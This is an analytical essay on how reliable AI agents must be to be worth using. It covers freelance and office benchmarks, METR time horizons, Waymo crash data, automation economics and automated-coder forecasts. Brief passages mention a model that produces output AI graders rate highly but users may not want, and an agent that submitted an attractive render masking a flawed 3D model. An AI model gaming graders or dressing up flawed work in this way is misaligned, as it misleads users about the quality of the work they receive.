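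Developers' announcements mix partial-credit scores with pass rates. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work that gives partial credit. OpenAI also says that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable on a legal test where an invented citation scores zero. The tests cover different work, so the marking may not explain the difference between the two results. But a law firm would learn more from the legal result, because it can't file a brief that is only partly correct.

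### Would a client accept it?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on jobs that freelancers had already done for money. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The 240 projects come from the freelance marketplace Upwork and include architecture, video, audio and 3D design (Scale AI, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 2025). The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200.

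The agent gets the client's brief and all the input files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025, the best agent, from the startup Manus, completed 2.5% of the freelance projects it was tested on. Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* puts the agents' earnings at no more than $1,810 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.3%, so the projects the best agent completed paid less than average.

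By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 could complete 16.1% of the freelance jobs it was tested on, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators finished. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better scaffolds, which let the agents operate graphical programs directly.

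At a success rate of 15.8%, trying Fable 5 on a $200 project saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than $31.60, which doesn't pay for much checking of a 3D model or an architect's plan. Human work in this test is also cheap, at about $21 an hour (the total value of the projects divided by the time they took), compared with the $150 that METR assumes for a skilled programmer. An agent with the same success rate would be much easier to justify against a more expensive professional.

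The standard is also higher than what an average freelancer achieves. Scale AI started with 550 projects and kept only those with complete, professional-quality work, so the human success rate is 100% by design, while a client hiring a freelancer would sometimes get unacceptable work.

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges. The judges ranked the new agents in the right order but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. For Opus 4.8, that means they accepted about 21% of projects when only 8.3% were good enough, so at least 60% of the projects they accepted were not. This could happen even if they rejected as much as 86% of the bad work, because bad projects were far more common than good ones.

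The AI judges failed for the same reason the agents did. To assess a project, a judge has to open the files in professional software and look at them as a client would. On one architecture job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model had flaws that only someone who opened it would notice.

### Mistakes that are harder to find

Office work often starts with finding the right information. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks. An agent has to work through thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in June 2026 the best model, Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

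The cost per task ranged from about 4 cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Fable 5. At Fable 5's price and a 3% success rate, each fully correct result costs more than $1,000. If someone also spends an hour checking each result, at METR's rate of $150 an hour, using Fable 5 saves money only on tasks that would cost about $6,000 or more to give to a person. A user who accepts a few unmet criteria would break even on much cheaper tasks.

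Weaker models tended to miss relevant files or produce unusable output. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A reviewer can spot unusable output at a glance, but may have to read the same sources as the agent to find a missing detail.

A more accurate agent can therefore cost more to use if its mistakes are harder to catch. In the customs example, suppose the agent gets 70% of declarations right and the clerk catches 99% of its mistakes. The average declaration then costs $149, $51 less than the broker charges. If a newer agent gets 85% right but the clerk catches only 90% of its subtler mistakes, the average cost rises to $357.

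### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can also measure how well agents do work that their own staff want done. OpenAI estimates how long each research task would take a person and how often its agents complete such tasks on their own. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI uses a framework from Epoch AI to sort the work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating results. Researchers rarely gave agents high-level planning to do.

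OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar reports that from August to October the agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that they successfully answered 72% of technical questions but completed only 29% of the jobs that involved building environments for training and testing models.

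These rates count only tasks that agents completed without human help, and help can make a large difference. OpenAI's September account, as Help Net Security reported it, said that people had stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks alone, they completed over 70% when people helped. (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* instead describes the September figure as covering all tasks of that length, in which case the calculation doesn't work.)

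A researcher who spends ten minutes redirecting an agent on a six-hour task may save most of a day, even though the task doesn't count as an autonomous success. OpenAI's researchers seem to value this help. Infobae reports that 27 out of 28 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The choice was hypothetical, and the researchers work for the company that makes the model.

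### How far real work lags behind the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He estimates from OpenAI's data that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. He puts the figure at about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

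To compare these with METR's horizons, Naam uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rule gives horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's. Part of that gap could come from the rule, since it extends METR's results to models METR hadn't measured. METR's published 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times OpenAI's figure and 21 times Google's.

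Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. This table shows the results of fitting METR's logistic curve to the two rates for each month, treating the tasks as if they took about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes.

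| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October result agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, though partly by luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's figures and this calculation uses them unadjusted. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double.

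But the slow growth of the 80% horizon is much less certain than its low level. If the success rate on the longer tasks in March had been 15% instead of 13%, the implied 80% horizon would have been under six minutes. It would then have roughly tripled by October, doubling every four and a half months. Naam used monthly results for different lengths of task, which are a better basis than two rates, but four months is a short time to establish a trend.

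#### Why the comparison may be unfair

METR's human times come from people who are new to each task. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates instead assume an expert up to ten times faster, correcting for the full tenfold difference would reduce Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Naam mentions this difference and points out that it can't explain the whole gap.

Researchers also give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, which benchmark designers try to exclude. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the logistic slope of 0.6 used earlier, this shortens the 80% horizon by more than half but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter. Naam raised his estimate for OpenAI to allow for such tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, so his 16 minutes is already longer than an estimate from the company's data alone would be.

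A change in the tasks people delegate can hide progress. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 80% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones. If researchers respond by raising the share of hard tasks from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate stays at 50%. If they instead stop delegating tasks that agents tend to fail, the overall rate will rise faster than the agent improves. OpenAI's published rates aren't enough to tell which effect was larger. Running the March and October models on the same sample of real tasks would show how much the agents themselves improved.

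### Marking, context and unclear goals

Strict marking explains part of the gap, and its effect is the easiest to isolate. In Epoch's October results, the same set of outputs scored 65% with partial credit, but none of the work was acceptable as it stood. Strict marking has its own errors, because professionals don't always agree on what is acceptable. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* cites a finding that experts agreed only 71% of the time on a subset of GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional tasks.

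In GDPval, experts compared work by AI and professionals without knowing which was which, and Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, models did well when the prompt contained the whole brief and all the data, but less well in jobs that depend on working out what a client really wants or on knowledge built up over time.

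GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, requires agents to find the information themselves. In one task about a private equity deal, the relevant facts are spread over about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The tasks are also long and difficult, so missing context can't fully explain the low scores.

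Other results suggest that a lack of context is often not the main problem. The freelance projects came with all the necessary files, but agents still failed most of them. Agents can do well with real documents when the question is precise. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in an Artificial Analysis test, whose questions ask for specific figures from spreadsheets and reports.

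Unclear goals cause a different kind of failure, in which the agent does what the user asked but not what they needed. *DAYJOB* (2026), from Surge AI, which sells training data and tests to AI developers, gives an example from a test of tax work. In the test, Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027.

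A benchmark that graded only the answer to Anna's question would have counted this as a success. Training on automatic scores might make the problem worse. The blogger thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, but that output may not be what the user wanted.

Users can supply missing context and clarify their goals in a better brief, but writing it takes time, which raises the success rate they need to break even. The climate researcher with the two-hour programming task broke even at a success rate of about 14%. If she needed an hour to explain her files and what she wanted, she would break even at about 64%. If the same job came up every week, she could reuse the brief, so the extra time per job would soon become small.

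## Why did earlier AI systems take so long to get from demonstration to everyday use?

A demonstration shows that a system can do a task at least once. Before people could rely on earlier AI systems every day, developers usually had to make failures thousands of times rarer, find enough customers to cover the cost of building the system, and fit it into work that people still did by hand. Self-driving cars took a long time mainly because they weren't reliable enough. Many image-recognition systems could have worked well enough, but they cost too much for any single firm to build.

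### Self-driving cars and the human crash rate

Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In November 2007, the US military's research agency held the DARPA Urban Challenge on a closed air base in California. Driverless cars had to cover about 60 miles of streets in traffic, and six of the eleven finalists finished. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, recalls in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close.

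Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened paid driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. It was giving 10,000 rides a week by May 2023 and 250,000 by April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The early successful drives were too short to provide much evidence about safety. By the 3/n rule, a car that drove 60 miles without a mistake could still be failing on about 5% of miles. Human drivers do far better than that. In September 2026, Waymo reported that by the end of June its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers, or one every 263,000 miles, and 185 for Waymo, or one every 1.5 million miles. At 13,000 miles a year, a person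 would take about 20 years to drive 263,000 miles.

A tester would need to log about 790,000 miles without an injury crash, or 13,000 times the length of the 2007 course, to show that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo completed its first million driverless miles only in early 2023, and reported two collisions over that distance that were serious enough for a police report (Waymo, 2023).

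Rarer crashes take even longer to measure. Over about 221 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo's safety page lists 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. That implies about 50 such crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be between about 82% and 99%. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 270 million miles, so nobody can yet say with confidence how Waymo compares on fatal crashes.

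Waymo made these comparisons itself, but outsiders have examined some of the evidence. eWeek describes a peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo reports its crashes to federal safety authorities.

Quartz also points out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped. In August 2026, anyone in Dallas could hail a driverless car on ordinary streets, but the company had not begun driverless tests on freeways there. Waymo opens its service in new cities to employees before the public. It met the human standard partly by choosing where to drive, much as an importer might let an agent handle only the declarations it usually gets right.

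Companies also run elaborate centres where staff help the cars remotely, so Karpathy finds the empty driver's seat a little deceptive. He suspects people are more involved than passengers expect, though he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. The crash rates therefore measure the cars and their remote staff together.

Occasional help can still be much cheaper than a driver. If one person earning $30 an hour could look after 20 cars (invented figures), the help would cost $1.50 per car per hour. But Waymo also has to pay for the cars, their sensors and their upkeep, and Karpathy considered the service uneconomical in October 2025. If he was right, Waymo had fewer crashes than human drivers before it was cheaper than they are.

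### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the years between demonstration and product a march of nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and he says that each further nine takes as much work as the last. By that rule, a developer who needs five nines (99.999%) has done only a fifth of the work when the demonstration succeeds. Karpathy estimates that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, with more to go.

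The history of self-driving fits the broad claim that most of the work comes after the first good demonstration. It can't confirm that each extra nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes the same amount of work, because nobody has published failure rates alongside the effort spent on reducing them, and Karpathy is unsure how many nines his team gained.

Waymo's published results don't show continued tenfold improvements in reliability either. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after about 170 million miles, and the same reduction after 270 million. If its cars had crashed a tenth as often over the last 100 million miles as they had before, the overall reduction would have risen to about 88%. However, Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and better software can prevent only some of the crashes that other drivers cause. The company was also expanding, and new streets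 may have offset some of the improvement.

Each extra nine of reliability may even cost more than the last. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that the last improvements in accuracy cost disproportionately more because an AI model's errors fall more and more slowly as developers add data and computing power. The image-recognition results they cite imply that cutting errors tenfold takes somewhere between 8 and 300 times as much data. The engineers' work per nine could still stay constant if a growing fleet collects data quickly enough. A developer without such a fleet should expect later nines to cost more.

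### Why a small bakery couldn't afford a camera

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues asked which jobs American firms could afford to automate with computer vision, software that recognises things in images. Most earlier studies had only counted the tasks AI might be able to do. Svanberg and colleagues surveyed people who knew each task about the accuracy it required, then estimated the cost of a system that accurate. They found that only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks went to work that a firm could automate for less than it would pay people.

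Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking food quality, such as whether ingredients have gone off, makes up about 6% of a baker's work. A system that did all of the checking would save

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

The study estimates that a complete system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Maintenance alone would cost about 17 times the saving.

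The study also priced a bare-bones system, assuming free data and computing and a small engineering team. The table compares the bare-bones and complete systems with a general-purpose model, whose prices are invented. It uses the study's assumptions that a system lasts five years and that future costs and savings lose 5% of their value a year. It leaves out the complete system's data and computing costs.

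| System | Cost to build | Yearly cost | Five-year cost | Bakers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete custom system | $1,765,000 | $242,840 | $2.87 million | 220 |
| Bare-bones custom system | $165,000 | $122,840 | $723,000 | 56 |
| General-purpose model | $10,000 | $5,000 | $33,000 | 3 |

The five bakers' checking is worth about $65,000 over the five years, so only the general-purpose model would pay. (Counting benefits as well as wages would cut the break-even numbers by about a third.)

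A custom system costs almost the same to build for one bakery as for a thousand. With bare-bones costs, firms could profitably automate only 49% of vision work, measured by wages. If a single system could do each task for the whole US economy, the share would be 88%. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sellers could reach that scale soon, because persuading thousands of firms to use the same service is slow and expensive.

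The 23% figure was a rough estimate. The engineering costs came from a single case study of a project that forecast a series of numbers and didn't involve images. The accuracy data stopped at 95%, but about 40% of the tasks needed higher accuracy. Still, changing any one cost assumption raised the share to 33% at most, so the conclusion that most vision work was too expensive to automate looks sound for its time.

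General-purpose models have since removed much of the cost of building a system. Many now accept photographs and written instructions, so a bakery can describe spoiled flour, attach a few examples and try the model the same day. The developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers, so a bakery shares that cost with users across the economy instead of paying for its own system. If a photograph takes 1,000 tokens, reading it costs about a fiftieth of a cent at the 2026 price of OpenAI's Luna.

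The bakery still has to buy a camera, connect it to the model and test the results. Testing can easily be the largest cost, because showing 99% accuracy takes about 300 correct answers in a row.

Svanberg and colleagues expected firms to keep needing specialised models. One case study was a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' pictures of broken ones, and no general model would have seen enough of those parts. A firm can now include reference pictures in its request, which may be enough for a few dozen parts but perhaps not for tens of thousands.

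Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, put the share worth automating within single firms at about 11% in 2026. They used a different method that lets firms automate part of a task, so the figure doesn't mean that automation had become less affordable. They also based their cost estimates on adapting small image models, the largest with 88 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the 11% is a poor guide to what a bakery could do with a large general-purpose model. They expect shared AI services to make many more tasks worth automating.

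All these estimates assume that the time a person spends on a task can be separated from the rest of the job. A baker who checks the flour while weighing it would save hardly any time by having a camera check it instead.

### Nine automated steps and a human tenth

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer published a model of production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Let V be the value of the product if every step is perfect, and q the quality of each step, from 0 to 1. The value of what a firm produces is then

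V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The reliabilities of the steps multiply, as they do in an agent's chain of steps, except that people may do some of the steps here. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor on the main consequence, that making one step more reliable raises the value of improving all the others.

Suppose a person does the last of ten steps in producing a report, which is worth $1,000 if every step is perfect. The table shows how much the firm gains when that person raises the quality of the step from 90% to 99%.

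| Quality of the other nine steps | Value with the tenth at 90% | Value with the tenth at 99% | Gain from better human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% each, done by people | $349 | $384 | $35 |
| 99% each, done by machines | $822 | $904 | $82 |
| 80% each, done by machines | $121 | $133 | $12 |

Automation raises the value of the remaining human work only when the machines are good enough. Good machines make careful human work on the tenth step more than twice as valuable as before, while bad machines cut its value to a third because the report will probably fail anyway.

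Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that automation changes how people spend their time. A worker freed from nine of the ten steps can give the tenth more attention and do it better. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American think tank EIG, gives the example of a lawyer who spends less time reviewing documents and takes more care over strategy. In the table, the report's value would rise from $349 to $904 if machines did nine steps at 99% and the extra attention raised the tenth to 99%.

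Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several steps together, even if the machines improve gradually. In the same report, raising one step from 90% to 99% increases the report's value by 10%. The first such improvement adds $35 and the ninth adds $75, because the report is worth more by then. If each improvement costs $45 per report and saves no wages, automating one step loses $10 per report, while automating all nine gains about $68, so a firm that tried them one at a time might give up after the first.

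*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the order of the steps can matter as well as their number. For example, if a person checks the work each time it returns from a machine, three automated steps in a row need one check, while three separated by human steps need three.

Workers may not benefit when their step becomes more valuable. In a theoretical model by Gans and Goldfarb, workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job. But the firm could use the time saved to produce more reports instead of better ones. If the ten steps used to take equal time, one person could now do the tenth step for ten reports, and the firm would need fewer people unless it could sell many more reports. The argument also fails once machines can do every step. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds that firms have more reason to automate jobs with only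 a few tasks, because they are more likely to be able to automate the whole job.

### Where software agents differ

A taxi company saves no wages if a person has to sit behind the wheel in case the car makes a mistake, so automation couldn't pay until it was very reliable. A programmer can save time with an agent that fails half the time, as long as checking its work is quick. Software agents could therefore become useful earlier in their development, at success rates that would have been worthless in a robotaxi.

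Agents can also retry with little loss when their mistakes are easy to undo, whereas a self-driving car can't undo a collision. But Karpathy thinks serious software is like driving in this respect, because one mistake can expose the personal details of millions of people.

New versions spread faster in software too. A developer can give a better model to every customer in a day, while a taxi company has to build each car. Karpathy accepted that this should make adoption much quicker. Patel suggested to him that self-driving developers spent much of their time teaching cars to understand what they saw, and that today's general-purpose models already have much of that ability. Karpathy only partly agreed, because the models still make many mistakes and have gaps in their abilities.

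In other ways, agents face a harder problem than cars. Driving is one task, and all of Waymo's 270 million miles are evidence about it. A general agent may do thousands of kinds of work, and a good record in one is weak evidence of reliability in the others. Agents also work so fast that failures that are rare per job can still happen often. If an agent caused a serious failure once in 263,000 jobs, a company running 50,000 jobs a day would have one about every five days.

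## What do the thresholds imply for tracking and forecasting progress?

As AI becomes steadily more reliable, each user sees a sudden change when it crosses their threshold, but the change across an economy is gradual because thresholds differ so much. Forecasts also depend on the threshold, so a prediction about what AI will do with a 50% success rate may come true years before the same prediction at 99%.

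### Sudden for one firm, gradual for an economy

Suppose the failure rates that tasks can tolerate are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 50% down to 0.01%. As many tasks then have a limit between 1% and 2% as between 0.1% and 0.2%. The whole range is 5,000-fold, or 12.3 halvings, so each time AI's failure rate halves, another 8% or so of all the tasks become usable. If AI fails at the same rate q on every task, the usable share is

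ln(0.5/q)/ln(5,000)

That is 27% of tasks when AI fails 5% of the time, 46% when it fails 1% of the time and 73% when it fails 0.1% of the time.

The importer in the customs example is one user in this economy and, without a clerk, can tolerate failures in 0.95% of declarations. At a failure rate of 1.9%, the agent costs $190 more per declaration than the broker. Halving the failure rate makes the costs equal, and halving it again makes the agent $95 cheaper. The importer's decision therefore flips at 0.95%, although the savings grow gradually from zero as the failure rate falls further.

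How long the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length takes to fall from 50% to 0.01% depends on the curve that links success to task length. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it would take about 4.6 years on the logistic curve used earlier, 3.8 years with a constant hazard, and 6.4 years on the Weibull curve.

The even spread is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual spread across an economy. If half of all tasks had error limits between 0.5% and 2%, they would become usable within about eight months of each other on the logistic curve, causing a jump across the whole economy. As a partial check, about 40% of the computer-vision tasks surveyed by Svanberg and colleagues needed accuracy above 95%, compared with 73% under the even spread, so the assumption may exaggerate how many tasks need very reliable AI.

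The spread of thresholds also affects whether progress seems to be slowing. An improvement from 50% to 75% success adds 25 points to a benchmark score, while one from 99.8% to 99.9% adds a tenth of a point. Both halve the failure rate, so under the even spread they make AI usable for the same number of additional tasks. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting a wall" need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. He thinks no measure of AI capability provides one. The share of tasks for which AI is usable would be such a scale for practical usefulness, but only if someone surveyed what tasks require.

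### The case for 50%

METR's main reason for preferring the 50% horizon is that it is the easiest to estimate. A run tells a tester most about the odds of success when its outcome is hardest to predict. To estimate those odds to a given precision, the number of runs needed is proportional to

1/(p(1 − p))

where p is the success rate. A tester needs about 25 times as many runs at 99% as at 50%, but only 1.6 times as many at 80%. The argument is therefore strong against a 99% horizon and fairly weak against an 80% one.

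In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein explains that METR wanted a single scale for measuring progress over many years. Most benchmarks eventually become too easy for models, so anyone tracking long-term progress had to compare one benchmark with another and judge roughly how much harder the new one was. Any fixed success rate would work for a single scale, provided horizons at other rates grow at a similar speed, which METR expects.

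### The case for a higher bar

Marcus accepts that Claude Mythos Preview is a real advance in coding, but he objects that 50% success isn't dependable performance. He also points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising. That is a fair reply to METR's expectation, which relies on two success rates that METR reads off the same fitted curve.

He also disputes the worry that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph by completing nearly all of METR's tasks. He thinks this is true only at the 50% threshold, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%. He has a point at 80%, where the model's horizon was about three hours, well below the 16 hours at which METR's measurements became unreliable. But at the current rate of growth, the 80% horizon would reach 16 hours in eight or nine months, so using a higher threshold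 only postpones the need for harder tasks.

Raising the reliability threshold also doesn't make the tasks more representative. Witkin thinks people risk reading too much even into the 80% figures. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score all of METR's tasks, none involves working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource.

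The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of success rate. Epoch AI describes a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that applied the time-horizon method to chess. It suggested that AI systems of the early 1990s had horizons of hours or days, because they could match chess players who thought for that long. Such a long horizon in chess did not imply that a computer could do a day's office work.

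### Reporting length, reliability and cost together

Another option is to publish enough figures for users to work out the answer themselves. The table gives example figures for an imaginary agent that repairs software, with a programmer paid $150 an hour. It assumes that a person checks every result, catches every failure and redoes the failed work.

| Human time | Success in one run | Success in all four runs | Cost of attempt | Cost of check | Average total with AI | Cost of a person |
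|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 80% | $0.50 | $7.50 | $11 | $37.50 |
| 1 hour | 80% | 60% | $4 | $30 | $64 | $150 |
| 4 hours | 55% | 35% | $40 | $150 | $460 | $600 |
| 16 hours | 30% | 12% | $400 | $750 | $2,830 | $2,400 |

This agent has an 80% horizon of one hour and a 50% horizon of a little over four hours. Someone who saw only the 80% figure might not try it on four-hour tasks, where it saves $140 each time, and the 50% figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent would save money at any task length.

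Users whose mistakes are expensive can enter their own losses. If the check missed 5% of failures and each missed failure cost $5,000, the saving on a four-hour task would shrink from $140 to $41. A report would also have to state how many tasks and runs each row is based on, where the tasks and human times came from, how the testers scored cheating and how many failures the check missed.

Parts of such a report already exist. OpenAI gives success rates by task length and kind of work, along with its researchers' daily spending on agents. The headline spending figures are per researcher, not per task, so the cost per success can't be calculated from them. OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's computing power, and separately how much of its staff, they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff,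 which roughly measure how much the agents are worth to people who already use them.

METR's expenditure horizon comes closer to accounting for cost. As The Decoder explains, it converts the agent's running costs, the computing used for experiments and human labour into one currency, and shows how much improvement each sum buys rather than whether the agent passed or failed. But it has covered only one project so far.

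A full report is expensive because people have to do real checks to measure checking costs, and each row needs enough tasks to be reliable. With the same budget, a tester could estimate one 50% horizon much more precisely. A long-running trend at 50% and an occasional full report would serve different readers, and METR could keep the 50% trend without anyone treating it as a guide to what they can delegate.

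### How long each extra requirement takes

The delay between a headline and practical use follows from the doubling time. Let D be the doubling time and R the ratio of the 50% horizon to the horizon at the success rate a user needs. The user then has to wait

D × log₂(R)

after AI reaches the same task length at 50%. The table gives the waits for a doubling time of 3.6 months, with ratios from the three curves used earlier.

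| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 28 months | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 41 months | 57 months |

The calculation assumes that horizons at all success rates grow equally fast, which is the assumption Marcus questions.

### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

Forecasts can differ without disagreeing if they use different success rates. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. She started from the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate in case the faster recent growth was real. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best 80% horizon at the end of the year, and their median was about 3.4 hours.

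The forecasts of a 24-hour horizon at 50% reliability and a 3.4-hour horizon at 80% could both be right. The first is about seven times as long as the second, and METR's published estimates for individual models have put the 50% horizon at roughly 4 to 11 times the 80% horizon.

Both now look too low for METR's tasks. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May, and Naam, writing in November, puts it at four hours. The newest models have a 50% horizon of about a working week, so any of those ratios implies an 80% horizon of at least 3.7 hours.

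The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would have been far too high for real work, since Naam's estimate for agents inside OpenAI is 16 minutes, about a thirteenth as long. A forecast of "the 80% horizon" therefore needs to name the tasks as well as the success rate.

In May, Marcus predicted that Mythos Preview would complete under 20% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. The index measures whether a client would accept the work. Claude Fable 5, a later model from the same company, completed 15.8%, which is consistent with the 20% figure but doesn't settle the 10% one. So a forecaster who expected rapid progress on METR's tasks and slow progress on work for paying clients would have done well on both.

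### When will AI replace a company's programmers?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group originally extended METR's trend until it reached the 80% horizon required for an automated coder.

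*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower requirement explains only about six months of that shift, since cutting it to a third saves 1.6 doublings and he estimated a doubling time of four months.

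He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which probably explains more of the change. A working year of 2,000 hours is 9.3 doublings from Mythos Preview's three hours, so the shorter doubling time brings it 14 months closer. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the update mentions no change in his requirement.

If the horizon doubles every four months from May 2026, it will reach the one-year requirement in mid-2029, a year after Kokotajlo's median. It can get there sooner only if the doubling time shortens, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether that will happen.

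By August the group was less confident in the requirement itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

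In the group's simple version of the uplift method, the extra speed (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. If it required an uplift of 32, as in the group's full model, it would arrive only three or four months later.

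The estimate of current uplift matters much more. Kokotajlo considers evidence ranging from a METR study that found an uplift as low as 1.04 to a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4. The same calculation gives 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4. METR thinks its study was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The method therefore relies on an uncertain starting point instead of an uncertain requirement.

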